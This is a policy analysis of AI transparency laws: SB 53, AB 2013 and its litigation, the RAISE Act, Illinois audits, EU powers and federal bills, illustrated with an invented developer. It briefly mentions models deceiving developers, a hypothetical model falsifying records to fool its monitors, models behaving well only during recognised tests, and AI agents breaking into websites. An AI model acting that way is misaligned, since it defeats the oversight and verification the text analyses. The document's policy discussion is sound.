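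The redaction rule also has a simpler weakness. SB 53 requires only summaries of a company's risk assessments. If Alder writes a detailed summary and blacks out one sentence, it must explain the redaction and keep the unredacted text. If it writes a vaguer summary without that sentence, it has redacted nothing and doesn't have to explain or keep anything. The ban on misleading statements prevents the worst omissions, but the rule still gives companies a reason to be vague. Legislators could fix this by requiring companies to list any significant test they left out of a summary and explain why.

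### What the state keeps confidential

Californians can normally ask to see government documents under the state's Public Records Act. SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents, summaries of the risks of internal use, and reports from covered employees. The California constitution requires the legislature to justify such an exemption. The legislature said these documents might contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident".

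That is a good reason to withhold a report about an unfixed security flaw. An employee's report might also identify her, even without her name, if only three people knew the facts in it. The case for secrecy is much weaker for a five-year-old report about a flaw that the company repaired within a week, yet the exemption covers each report in full and has no end date. The legislature could have had redacted copies released after a few years, although companies might then have been less frank in their reports.

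The summaries about internal use are the most secret of the three kinds of report. Only staff with a specific need to know may see them. The clause that lets officials forward the other two kinds to the legislature does not mention internal-use summaries, so legislators have no clear way to learn from them whether the rules on internal use are working.

The first anonymised yearly reports, on incidents and on what employees have reported, are due on 1 January 2027. A report might state that the Office of Emergency Services reviewed four incidents, that three involved a model deceiving its developer, and that two arose from internal use. Readers could follow the trend from year to year, but they might not learn whether the four incidents happened at four companies or at one.

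A report of no incidents could mean that models had behaved well, that companies hadn't noticed misbehaviour, or that the events fell outside the narrow definition. Since California decided that the Hugging Face intrusion did not qualify, a report of no incidents for 2026 would be poor evidence that the year was safe.

### What publication can cost

Publication can help attackers, but most of the danger comes from a small part of what a company knows. That part includes the exact wording that got past a model's safeguards, the settings of a filter, the details of an unrepaired flaw, and the step in making a pathogen where the model helped most. An attacker gains much less from learning how many people tested the model, for how long, or who approved its release. The danger also falls over time as tricks stop working.

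Comparative results are a harder case. If Alder reports that its safeguards stop 70% of dangerous requests and a rival reports 99%, a would-be poisoner learns which model to try, though a determined one could find that out by trying both. Customers, journalists and legislators also learn which company needs to improve. Alder should usually publish the figure, perhaps after a short delay to fix the worst problems.

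Imitation by rivals mainly harms the company being copied. Alder could lose an expensive advantage if it revealed how it designed a model, mixed its training data or cut the cost of training. It might also lose something if rivals copied its safety tests, but everyone else would benefit, so the public has little reason to help Alder keep those tests secret.

Courts expect companies to support their claims that something is a trade secret. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now called SpaceXAI), sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It argued, among other things, that the law would take its trade secrets without compensation. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* reports that Judge Jesus Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found xAI's claims "generalized" and "abstract". xAI had not shown, for example, that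 its methods of cleaning data were distinctive, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without going to court. That suggests a high-level summary needn't reveal much of value, though it doesn't prove that xAI had nothing to lose. AB 2013 also covers systems that companies released before the law existed, which somewhat strengthens the complaint about compensation. SB 53 is less open to this objection because it lets companies redact trade secrets.

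Publishing a test can also spoil it. If Alder publishes its exam questions and answers, they may end up in the training data of its next model and of its rivals' models, which could then score well from memory. Publishing a detailed account of a test for deception could be worse, because a model trained on it might recognise the test and behave well only during it.

Publication does this harm only if it reveals the questions, answers, marking schemes or recognisable details of the set-up. Alder can safely publish the subject of a test, the number of questions, and the scores of human experts and of its models. It can also publish a few sample questions if it never uses them again. SB 53 doesn't list protecting tests as a ground for redaction, but a company could probably rely on public safety if the test concerned weapons. It would rarely need to, since a summary doesn't have to include the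 questions.

### A biological test and its four audiences

In Alder's trial with 40 biology graduates, the half with the model scored 58% on average and the other half scored 41%. Alder's threshold was 70%. Suppose the laboratory procedure the graduates planned was a stage in growing a dangerous virus, and the model helped most with one step.

| Audience | Its job | What it needs | What it can do without |
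|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Judge whether the company deserves trust, and press for changes | Scores, group sizes, the threshold, who took part, whether safeguards were on, known weaknesses of the test | The name of the procedure and the step |
| Vetted researchers | Judge whether the test measures the danger | The tasks, marking scheme, individual scores and some of the participants' conversations with the model | The company's internal emails and business plans |
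| Auditor | Check that the published account is true and that the company kept its promises | Original records, a list of all the tests, dates, approvals and every redacted passage | Copies to take away |
| Regulator | Decide whether to enforce the law, warn someone or propose new rules | The full findings, the company's reasoning, the auditor's concerns and comparable results from rivals | Most of the raw data, unless it finds a problem |

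The public can learn a lot without learning anything about viruses. It can see that the model helped, that the result was below Alder's threshold, and that 20 people per group is rather few. It can also ask why Alder chose 70%.

Researchers need the individual scores because averages can mislead. If the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary, was 15 points in each group, a 95% confidence interval for the model's true benefit would run from about 7 to 27 points. If it was 30 points, the interval would run from about minus 2 to 36, so the model might not have helped at all. An average of 58% could also mean that five people scored 90% and the other 15 scored about 47%. That would be alarming because a terrorist group may need only one person who can do the work.

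The researchers would also have to read the tasks, because a high score on an unrealistic plan is weak evidence of performance in a real laboratory. Vetting should check their expertise, their security and their reasons for wanting access. Alder shouldn't vet them alone, because it could then choose people unlikely to criticise it. SB 53 doesn't give independent researchers any access, so at present they depend on the company's invitation.

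An auditor has less need to judge the biology. It should find out whether Alder set the 70% threshold before or after seeing the results, and whether Alder ran an undisclosed second trial. It should also read the redacted passages and check that the stated reasons for redacting them are true. The auditor can do much of this on Alder's premises, which reduces the risk of a leak.

The regulator may need the dangerous details that the public should not have. If the model makes one step much easier, the state might want to warn companies that sell the necessary materials. But SB 53 does not require Alder to send officials anything fuller than the public report on a model it releases, and the confidential summaries cover only internal use. The European Union's AI Office is better placed because it receives a separate report with the company's reasoning and sample outputs.

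Each extra reader adds some risk of a leak, and a state office that held every company's biological test results would attract spies. For the most dangerous details, officials could read the documents at the company and keep only their conclusions. The risk of leaks is a much weaker objection to sharing scores and group sizes, which ought to be public anyway.

### Can a state force a company to speak?

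The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects companies from some laws that force them to speak, as well as from laws that silence them. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts use.

| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone must say | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The law fails |
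| Intermediate scrutiny, or *Central Hudson* | For commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | Uncertain |
| *Zauderer* review | For "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | The law survives |

Courts have applied *Zauderer* to country-of-origin labels on meat. A state would have far more trouble making a butcher print an opinion on whether people should eat meat. Many disclosures fall between the two, so a case can depend on how a court classifies the disclosure.

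*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is an important precedent for AI companies. X Corp., which runs the social network formerly called Twitter, challenged a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderated content. The lower court applied the lenient *Zauderer* test. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, decided that the reports were not commercial speech and blocked the requirement under strict scrutiny. The law required companies to discuss categories such as hate speech, racism and misinformation, and deciding what belongs in those categories is a political judgement. The judges suggested that the state could still make a company disclose its terms of service and existing moderation policies.

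Courts have not distinguished fact from opinion very predictably. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that in 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a local rule that made shops warn customers about radiation from mobile phones. Courts later rejected warnings about cancer from acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger. AI companies could cite those later rulings, since experts also disagree about catastrophic risk.

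### The climate ruling and SB 53

On 9 November 2026, a divided Ninth Circuit panel applied the distinction to two California climate laws in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the state may, for now, make large companies report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, because these are commercial facts that matter to investors. It probably can't make them report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or the financial risks that climate change poses to them.

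The court's reasons for rejecting the climate-risk reports are the most relevant to AI. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the reports would have required companies to predict uncertain future conditions and judge how climate change should influence their strategy. The court saw this as forcing companies to express subjective views on a contested political subject within a framework set by the state.

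None of these rulings concerns SB 53, but some of its duties seem more open to legal challenge than others. A release date or a test score is a fact about a company's own product, much like its emissions. A framework is also partly factual, since it describes what the company does. A statement that a model poses a low risk of catastrophe is a prediction about a kind of catastrophe the state has defined. A company that considers such a catastrophe far-fetched could object that SB 53 forces it to discuss the subject on California's terms.

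California could reasonably answer that SB 53 lets the company choose its own thresholds and tests, and write that it thinks the danger is negligible. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage these risks, without prescribing a standard. That is closer to publishing an existing policy, which the judges in *X Corp.* seemed willing to allow. The required summaries also concern assessments the company has already made. On balance, the reports of tests and results look fairly safe from legal challenge, but any duty to publish an overall judgement of risk looks less so.

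For the same reason, an American state might struggle to copy Europe's requirement that companies explain why they consider a model's risks acceptable. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements, to connect each disclosure to a product, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. A state that followed this advice would have a stronger case in court, but readers would get test scores without the company's argument that the scores justified releasing the model.

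Evidence also mattered in the climate case. The court credited studies showing that emissions fell about 7% to 8% when companies had to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy. It rejected California's claim that the law would prevent misleading advertising, because the state hadn't shown that such advertising was routine. If a company challenged SB 53, the state would need evidence that publishing safety information does some good.

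The court also suggested that California could regulate emissions directly instead of requiring climate-risk reports. By the same reasoning, a court that applied strict scrutiny to an AI disclosure law might consider a rule about safety practices less restrictive, since it controls conduct and not speech. Politicians, however, chose disclosure because it was milder than SB 1047's safety rules.

If a court did strike down one of SB 53's duties, the others could survive, because the law contains a clause that separates them.

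### xAI's lawsuit

The main test of an AI disclosure law so far is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, filed on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continued.

Judge Bernal refused on 4 March 2026. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare AI models on the market. xAI had argued that California's real aim was to root out bias in training data. Bernal replied that this idea came from a supporter's testimony and that the law doesn't require disclosures about bias. But he applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the *Zauderer* test, which is easier for the state to meet. He also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its First Amendment claim, as Sokhansanj and Arnold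 report.

xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied in July that the law served "an important governmental interest" in giving the public information, as Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, reports. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) filed a brief on the state's side with a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups.

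The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, also took California's side on this point. It argued in *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate, useful information about commercial products. On this view, the First Amendment protects the public's interest in receiving information as well as the company's interest in keeping quiet. The argument is strongest for facts that only the company has, and much weaker for opinions the state wants it to express.

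*9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case at the hearing on 18 November and mentioned recent Ninth Circuit decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), so AB 2013 remains in force.

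California seems likely to win this appeal, although judges' questions are an imperfect guide to how they will rule. A win would only keep the law in force while the case continues, and xAI could still succeed later with better evidence. The wider effects of a loss would depend on the court's reasons. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could threaten existing and future transparency laws. If the court found only that AB 2013 required too much detail, California could shorten the list. If it decided that facts about how a company builds its product are not commercial speech at all, SB 53's transparency reports would also be at serious legal risk.

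## How can anyone check that the disclosures are true?

Even if the courts uphold every disclosure law, a company can still publish something untrue. Alder, the invented large developer, writes its own framework, chooses and runs most of the tests, and then writes the summary that the public reads. Some of its claims would be much easier to check than others:

- Alder reports a model's score on a public test. Anyone with access to the released model can repeat the test, but a different score may only mean that Alder tested a version without its safeguards.
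- Alder reports that an outside group tested the model for two weeks. The group knows whether this is true, though its contract may stop it from speaking.
- Alder reports that biology graduates scored 58% with the model's help. Each graduate knows what she wrote, but only Alder has all the marked answers.
- Alder reports that it set its 70% threshold before it saw those scores. Only its dated internal records can show this.
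- Alder tells the state that Heron, the model it uses for its own research, poses little risk. Nobody outside can test Heron without Alder's permission.

The claims that matter most for catastrophic risk are mostly the hardest to check. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes this a central criticism of California's law. It argues that SB 53 has "no systematic way to verify compliance", so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

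### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53 addresses false disclosures by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with a framework. The ban in the enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), isn't limited to the documents the law requires, so it could also apply to a blog post or a company's testimony to legislators.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith among the changes that legislators made to answer the bill's opponents. A company has to meet both conditions. Suppose Alder writes that a model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, and this turns out to be false:

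- If Alder tested the model carefully and the graders made a mistake that a normal review would miss, the exception should protect it.
- If Alder's head of safety sincerely believed the claim but never ordered a test, she acted in good faith, but the statement was probably not reasonable.
- If she had seen an alarming result and ignored it, Alder would probably fail both conditions.

The attorney general would need Alder's internal records to tell these cases apart. SB 53 requires a company to keep the text it redacts, but not its test results, marked answers or internal warnings. A careful company will keep those anyway, but a careless or dishonest one may have few left by the time anyone asks.

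The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, so if Alder repeated a false claim in three system cards, the attorney general could argue for $3 million. Alder takes in about $77 million a week, so delaying a profitable release by one day could cost it more than either sum. The fine alone is a weak deterrent, but a proven lie would also damage Alder's reputation with customers and investors, and SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place.

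### An accusation against OpenAI

In February 2026, soon after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as having "High" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people or sabotaging work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

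OpenAI denied the accusation and told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber ability with the ability to work autonomously for long periods, and it didn't think this model had the second ability. It accepted that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

This remains an allegation, not a finding. The two sides disagreed more about what OpenAI had promised to do than about what it had done. The Midas Project could make its case because OpenAI had published a framework and an account of the release, and outsiders could compare them. That comparison could not have revealed a made-up test result.

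States have mostly used older laws against AI companies. Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) notes that a few states have sued, or are considering suing, over AI agents that broke into other organisations' websites, generally under consumer-protection law. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion follows that pattern.

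### New York's supervising office

New York will have officials whose regular job is to read what companies submit. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, will administer the RAISE Act. The New York State Senate made the office answerable to the department's superintendent.

The regulator's first tool is registration. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as published by Public.Law, bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. A company must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. It must also pay a share towards the system. Although the regulator depends on company money, a company can't withhold this compulsory payment if it dislikes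 what the regulator finds.

Through registration, the state mainly learns who the companies are and whom to contact. The National Law Review describes a separate penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file the statement or giving false information in it. That comes to $365,000 a year, a trivial sum for Alder. The ban on operating without a statement could matter much more, but The Paypers reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against a company that failed to register.

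Larger penalties apply to the disclosures themselves. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one if, for example, a company publishes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the new office enforces some duties and the attorney general enforces others.

New York Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit on 17 November 2026. The unit will lead her office's enforcement of the RAISE Act and give technical help to the office's other investigators, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). It was still hiring lawyers in late November. It will also cover chatbots, scams and data privacy, so frontier developers won't have its full attention.

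The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. James had already asked AI workers in September to report dangerous and potentially illegal activity, which could partly make up for the gap.

An office that receives documents every quarter can notice things that a single reader might miss. If Alder's framework promises that experts review all of Heron's work, but an internal-use summary mentions work that nobody reviewed, DIGIT can ask why. It can also compare Alder with its rivals. But if Alder invents a result and repeats it consistently, careful reading won't reveal the invention.

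To check the disclosures, the state needs people who can test models. Governor Kathy Hochul has launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital. The Paypers reports that the center will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The center could repeat some tests on released models without a company's help. It would need the company to give it access to check a biological trial with the safeguards switched off, or anything about an unreleased model.

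### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union has stronger powers on paper. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information from them. If these are not enough to assess compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through its programming interface or source code.

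The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can apply to a company that answers a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. For Alder, 3% would be $120 million, which is 120 times California's maximum for one violation.

The power to evaluate a model matters more for verification than the size of the fine. A Californian official who doubts Alder's reported score has to find evidence that Alder misled people, while a European official may be able to have the model tested. Officials still have to choose which models to examine and find people who can examine them well. Providers of models on the European market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

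### Illinois's independent audits

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents Illinois's yearly audits as a move from transparency to verification.

Under the text that the Illinois General Assembly passed, the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, includes both conditions, while DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) gives only the January date. If Birch, the invented start-up, first earned more than $500 million in 2028, it would qualify on 1 January 2029 and its audit duty would begin on 1 April.

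From then on, the company must "annually retain" an auditor, but the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. Alder could hire one in late 2028 and receive the report in 2029. The public may therefore not see the first results until more than a year after the duty begins.

The firms also differ on what the auditor checks. Levi and colleagues describe an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations, but the statute limits the audit to one section. That section covers the framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk, redactions and the ban on misleading statements. The duties to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and register with the state are in other sections, so the auditor would check Alder's handling of incidents only against any promises Alder makes about it in its framework.

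The audit covers the section that bans misleading statements, so the auditor has to consider whether Alder's public claims are true, as well as whether Alder published the right documents on time. The table lists the Act's main rules for the audit.

| Subject | What the Act requires | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The report must disclose the audit staff's conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages conflicts. | Whether a separate consulting contract counts as a financial interest |
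| Payment | The company may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. | Whether an auditor will go easy on a company that can replace it next year |
| Competence | The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, and must have experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. | Who decides whether an auditor is good enough, since the Act creates no licence |
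| Access | The auditor may see all reasonably necessary materials, including the full text of redacted documents. | Whether "materials" include the model itself |
| Findings | The report must describe whether the company "substantially complied", any material deviations and the reasons for them, the company's internal controls, and the audit's methods. | How serious a failure can be before compliance is no longer substantial |
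| Publication | Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. | Who writes the summary |

The company may make the auditor work on its premises and may forbid copying or even note-taking. These restrictions are reasonable for a document that describes how to grow a virus, but if Alder applied them to everything, the auditor would struggle to compare hundreds of records or defend its conclusions later. The auditor could describe the restrictions in its methods section so that readers would know how much it could check.

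Alder also decides which passages of the audit report to redact before publication, on the same grounds as for its other documents. The state receives only the redacted copy, and DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full report. But the Act exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" state officials from public-records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some of them, perhaps during a lawsuit.

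The auditor can see everything but can't punish anyone, and the attorney general, who can sue, may not see the passage that would give him a reason to. The next year's auditor is a partial check, because she can read the previous report unredacted and judge whether Alder's reasons for the redactions were honest. Legislators could solve the problem by letting state officials read the full report at the company's offices.

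If Alder skips the audit, it faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. A critical report carries no automatic penalty, though it could help the attorney general prove that Alder broke the law. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor that does a poor job.

### Complying with a framework and being safe

An audit of this kind checks whether a company did what it promised and truthfully described what it did, not whether the model is safe.

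In Alder's biological trial, the auditor might confirm that Alder set the 70% threshold in advance, that the graders marked the answers fairly, and that the average really was 58%. Alder would deserve a clean report on those points. The model could still be dangerous if the exercise was unrealistic, if 70% was too high, or if a more skilled group would have got much more out of the model. To find out, someone would have to design and run a better test, which Illinois doesn't require the auditor to do.

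Alder could also release a harmless model without the committee approval that its framework requires. The auditor should report this, but the breach would not show that the model was dangerous.

A compliance audit is still useful. If outsiders can trust that Alder reported the 58% score accurately, they can focus on whether the test was any good. The auditor's assessment of internal controls may be even more useful, because it should show whether the people responsible for safety have enough authority to delay a release.

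But audits also give companies a new reason to be vague. If Alder promised that two named experts would approve every release, it could easily fail an audit, while a rival that promised only "appropriate review" would pass almost whatever it did. A good auditor would report that the rival's promise was too vague to check, but the Act doesn't require the rival to make a clearer one.

### Carnegie's "trust but verify" approach

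Bommasani and colleagues described their principles for California as rooted in "trust but verify". In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a long guide to putting that idea into practice. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), under SB 53 the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them because companies have most of the technical expertise. Public bodies then verify the companies' claims.

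They argue that California's early choices will shape how it manages AI risks for years. These include which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort reports of incidents. They also make three broad recommendations for what should follow SB 53:

- California should strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning the people and organisations able to test models and check companies' work.
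- It should make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.
- It should prepare for the possibility that AI fully automates AI research, which could greatly speed up progress.

The first recommendation is in effect an admission that the approach's provisions for verification are underdeveloped. Ziosi and colleagues write that the approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims", but Americans for Responsible Innovation can find no systematic way to do so in SB 53. The enacted text supports the critics on this point. California's officials must review incident reports, and the attorney general can sue, but the law gives neither a routine power to inspect a company's records or test its models. Legislators removed the audit requirement, which would have come closest to such a power.

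Ziosi and colleagues would probably accept much of this, since they call SB 53 a first step and say it should not be the last word. Their argument that the law produces evidence for later policy is reasonable, but it depends on the evidence being accurate. If companies' early reports are unreliable, legislators could unknowingly base the next rules on them.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should embed outside evaluators, and Anthropic committed to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

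An evaluator embedded in the company could address several weaknesses of a yearly audit. An auditor arrives after the tests and reads the records the company kept. An embedded evaluator could watch a test as it happens, see the results before anyone summarises them, and examine a model like Heron that outsiders never get to use. She could also ask for a different test if the planned one seemed too easy. She would then come closer to judging safety than Illinois requires auditors to.

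The main drawback is that the arrangement is voluntary. Unless a contract or law protects the evaluator, Alder could limit what she sees, delay her report or end the arrangement after an unwelcome finding. Outsiders would also need to know what she may publish, since Anthropic redacted part of METR's report on its research. An evaluator who spends months among a company's staff may also come to share their views.

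The pledges deserve some credit, but their value depends on terms that a reader can check: who chooses the evaluators, who pays them, which models they can test, and whether they can publish a disagreement without the company's approval. If a company also promised these terms in its framework, SB 53 would require it to keep the promise, at least until it changed the framework.

### Are there enough competent auditors?

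Opponents of mandatory audits can argue that too few people know how to do them. The California State Assembly explained in 2025 that SB 53's audits would not begin until 2030 so that "the nascent industry of AI auditors" would have time to grow. Illinois has allowed about 18 months from the governor's signature.

The strength of this objection depends on what the auditor has to do. Many firms know how to check dates, approvals and internal controls, and to compare a published summary with the original records. Far fewer people can judge whether a test of deception or virus design is sound. Illinois mainly requires the more common skills, and its wording allows an accounting firm to contract specialists. The objection would be much stronger against a law that required an outsider to certify every model as safe.

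The number of audits should be manageable because only large frontier developers need one. A shortage of auditors might delay a few reports or make them expensive, but companies of that size can afford them. The legal duty should also encourage more firms to offer audits, since they will know that customers exist.

Auditors' independence may be harder to secure than their competence. Suppose eight companies need audits and four firms can do them, with two clients each. A firm that lost one client after a harsh report would lose half its income from this work. Illinois's rule against payment for a favourable result doesn't remove this pressure to be lenient.

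Experts also move between the organisations involved. The Carnegie report is unusually open about this. One of its 13 writers now works at Anthropic and another at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' reports under SB 53. One of its five advisers has since joined OpenAI. None of this shows that their work was biased, and governments need people who understand the companies. A strict ban on past or future ties would exclude many of the best-qualified auditors, so disclosing those ties and requiring a waiting period before an auditor joins a client seem more practical.

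California has considered a public register of auditors. AB 1405, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency and that the public could report their misconduct. A register would help companies find auditors and help the state notice bad ones, but enrolment alone wouldn't show that an auditor was competent. Licensing could do more than a register. DLA Piper notes that a draft federal bill would have the government license independent verification organisations, and that Virginia has ordered a study of them.

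Legislators could also change who hires the auditors. Illinois already plans to charge each large developer a share of the cost of running the state's law. It could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself. Alder would still pay for the audit but could not replace an auditor that criticised it.

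## What would a federal law require, and would state laws survive it?

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a disclosure law for frontier developers. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that states were still regulating AI without comprehensive federal legislation. A federal law could extend disclosure duties nationwide, but it could also cancel the duties that California, New York and Illinois have already created.

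The two most developed proposals in Congress come from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In June 2026 they released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. On 23 July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Anthropic has also shared its own draft bill with members of Congress.

The table compares these proposals with SB 53. It draws on the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the June draft, the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's account of Anthropic's draft.

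| | SB 53 | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Revenue above $500 million | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Over $500 million a year earned from AI, or over $1 billion a year spent on AI research |
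| What the public sees | Frameworks and reports on new models | Frameworks and reports on new models | The same, plus redacted audit reports | Safety plans and reports on new models |
| Who receives incident reports | California's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | A center in the Commerce Department, within 15 days | The Commerce Department, within 72 hours | The Commerce Department |
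| Who checks | No routine outside check | Licensed auditors | A yearly auditor, plus licensed assessors at the largest companies | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |
| State laws it would override | None | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Laws on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date | Some laws on the same three subjects |

### The June draft

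The 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act also covered jobs and cybersecurity, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. The draft's rules for frontier developers largely follow the state laws. Trahan's office wrote in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would "elevate leading state-level" laws on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers to national standards.

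The draft goes further than California on audits. Companies would have to hire a licensed auditor within a year of enactment and every six months after that, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The auditor would check whether a company had followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough.

The draft also changes the definition of a critical safety incident. An event could count even if nobody was hurt, but the definition would no longer include a model deceiving its developer. For example, a hypothetical company, Alder, would have to report it if thieves copied the weights of Heron, the model it uses for research, but might not have to report that Heron had falsified records to fool its monitors.

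The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the draft within hours. Groups representing industry, civil society and labor opposed it too, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The FRONTIER Act keeps SB 53's two public documents, the framework and the transparency report, but it closes several of the gaps in California's law:

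- A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. A company could no longer comply simply by promising very little, unless the official set very low requirements.
- A company that redacted a published document would have to send the Under Secretary the full text.
- The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control would count as an incident even if it hurt nobody, and so would the kind of deception that SB 53 covers.
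- Fines of up to $1 million per violation, for each day it continued, would apply to every frontier developer. Birch, the invented start-up, could be fined for ignoring its duties, which it can't be under SB 53.

OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion under this definition. It could still have argued, as Heidy Khlaaf did, that the agents were following its directions and that it never lost control.

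In other respects the bill is weaker than SB 53. It bans false statements only in certain documents that it requires, such as transparency reports and registration statements. In a transparency report, a false statement is banned only if the developer makes it knowingly. Under California's broader ban, the attorney general could challenge a misleading blog post. The bill also lacks the June draft's section on whistleblowers, which covered contractors as well as employees.

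The largest companies would also have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Under Secretary and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. This would apply to "very large" frontier developers, defined as those that, over three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. At least every six months, the organization would report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company couldn't edit the report before the government saw it. The public would get a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

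These assessors would judge whether a company's precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That comes much closer to judging safety than an Illinois audit does, but the test is hard to apply. Suppose a model would bring $1 billion in benefits and might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. The model passes if the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000, because the expected loss is $100 million, but fails if the chance is 1 in 500, because the expected loss is $2 billion. Nobody can currently tell those two cases apart with confidence.

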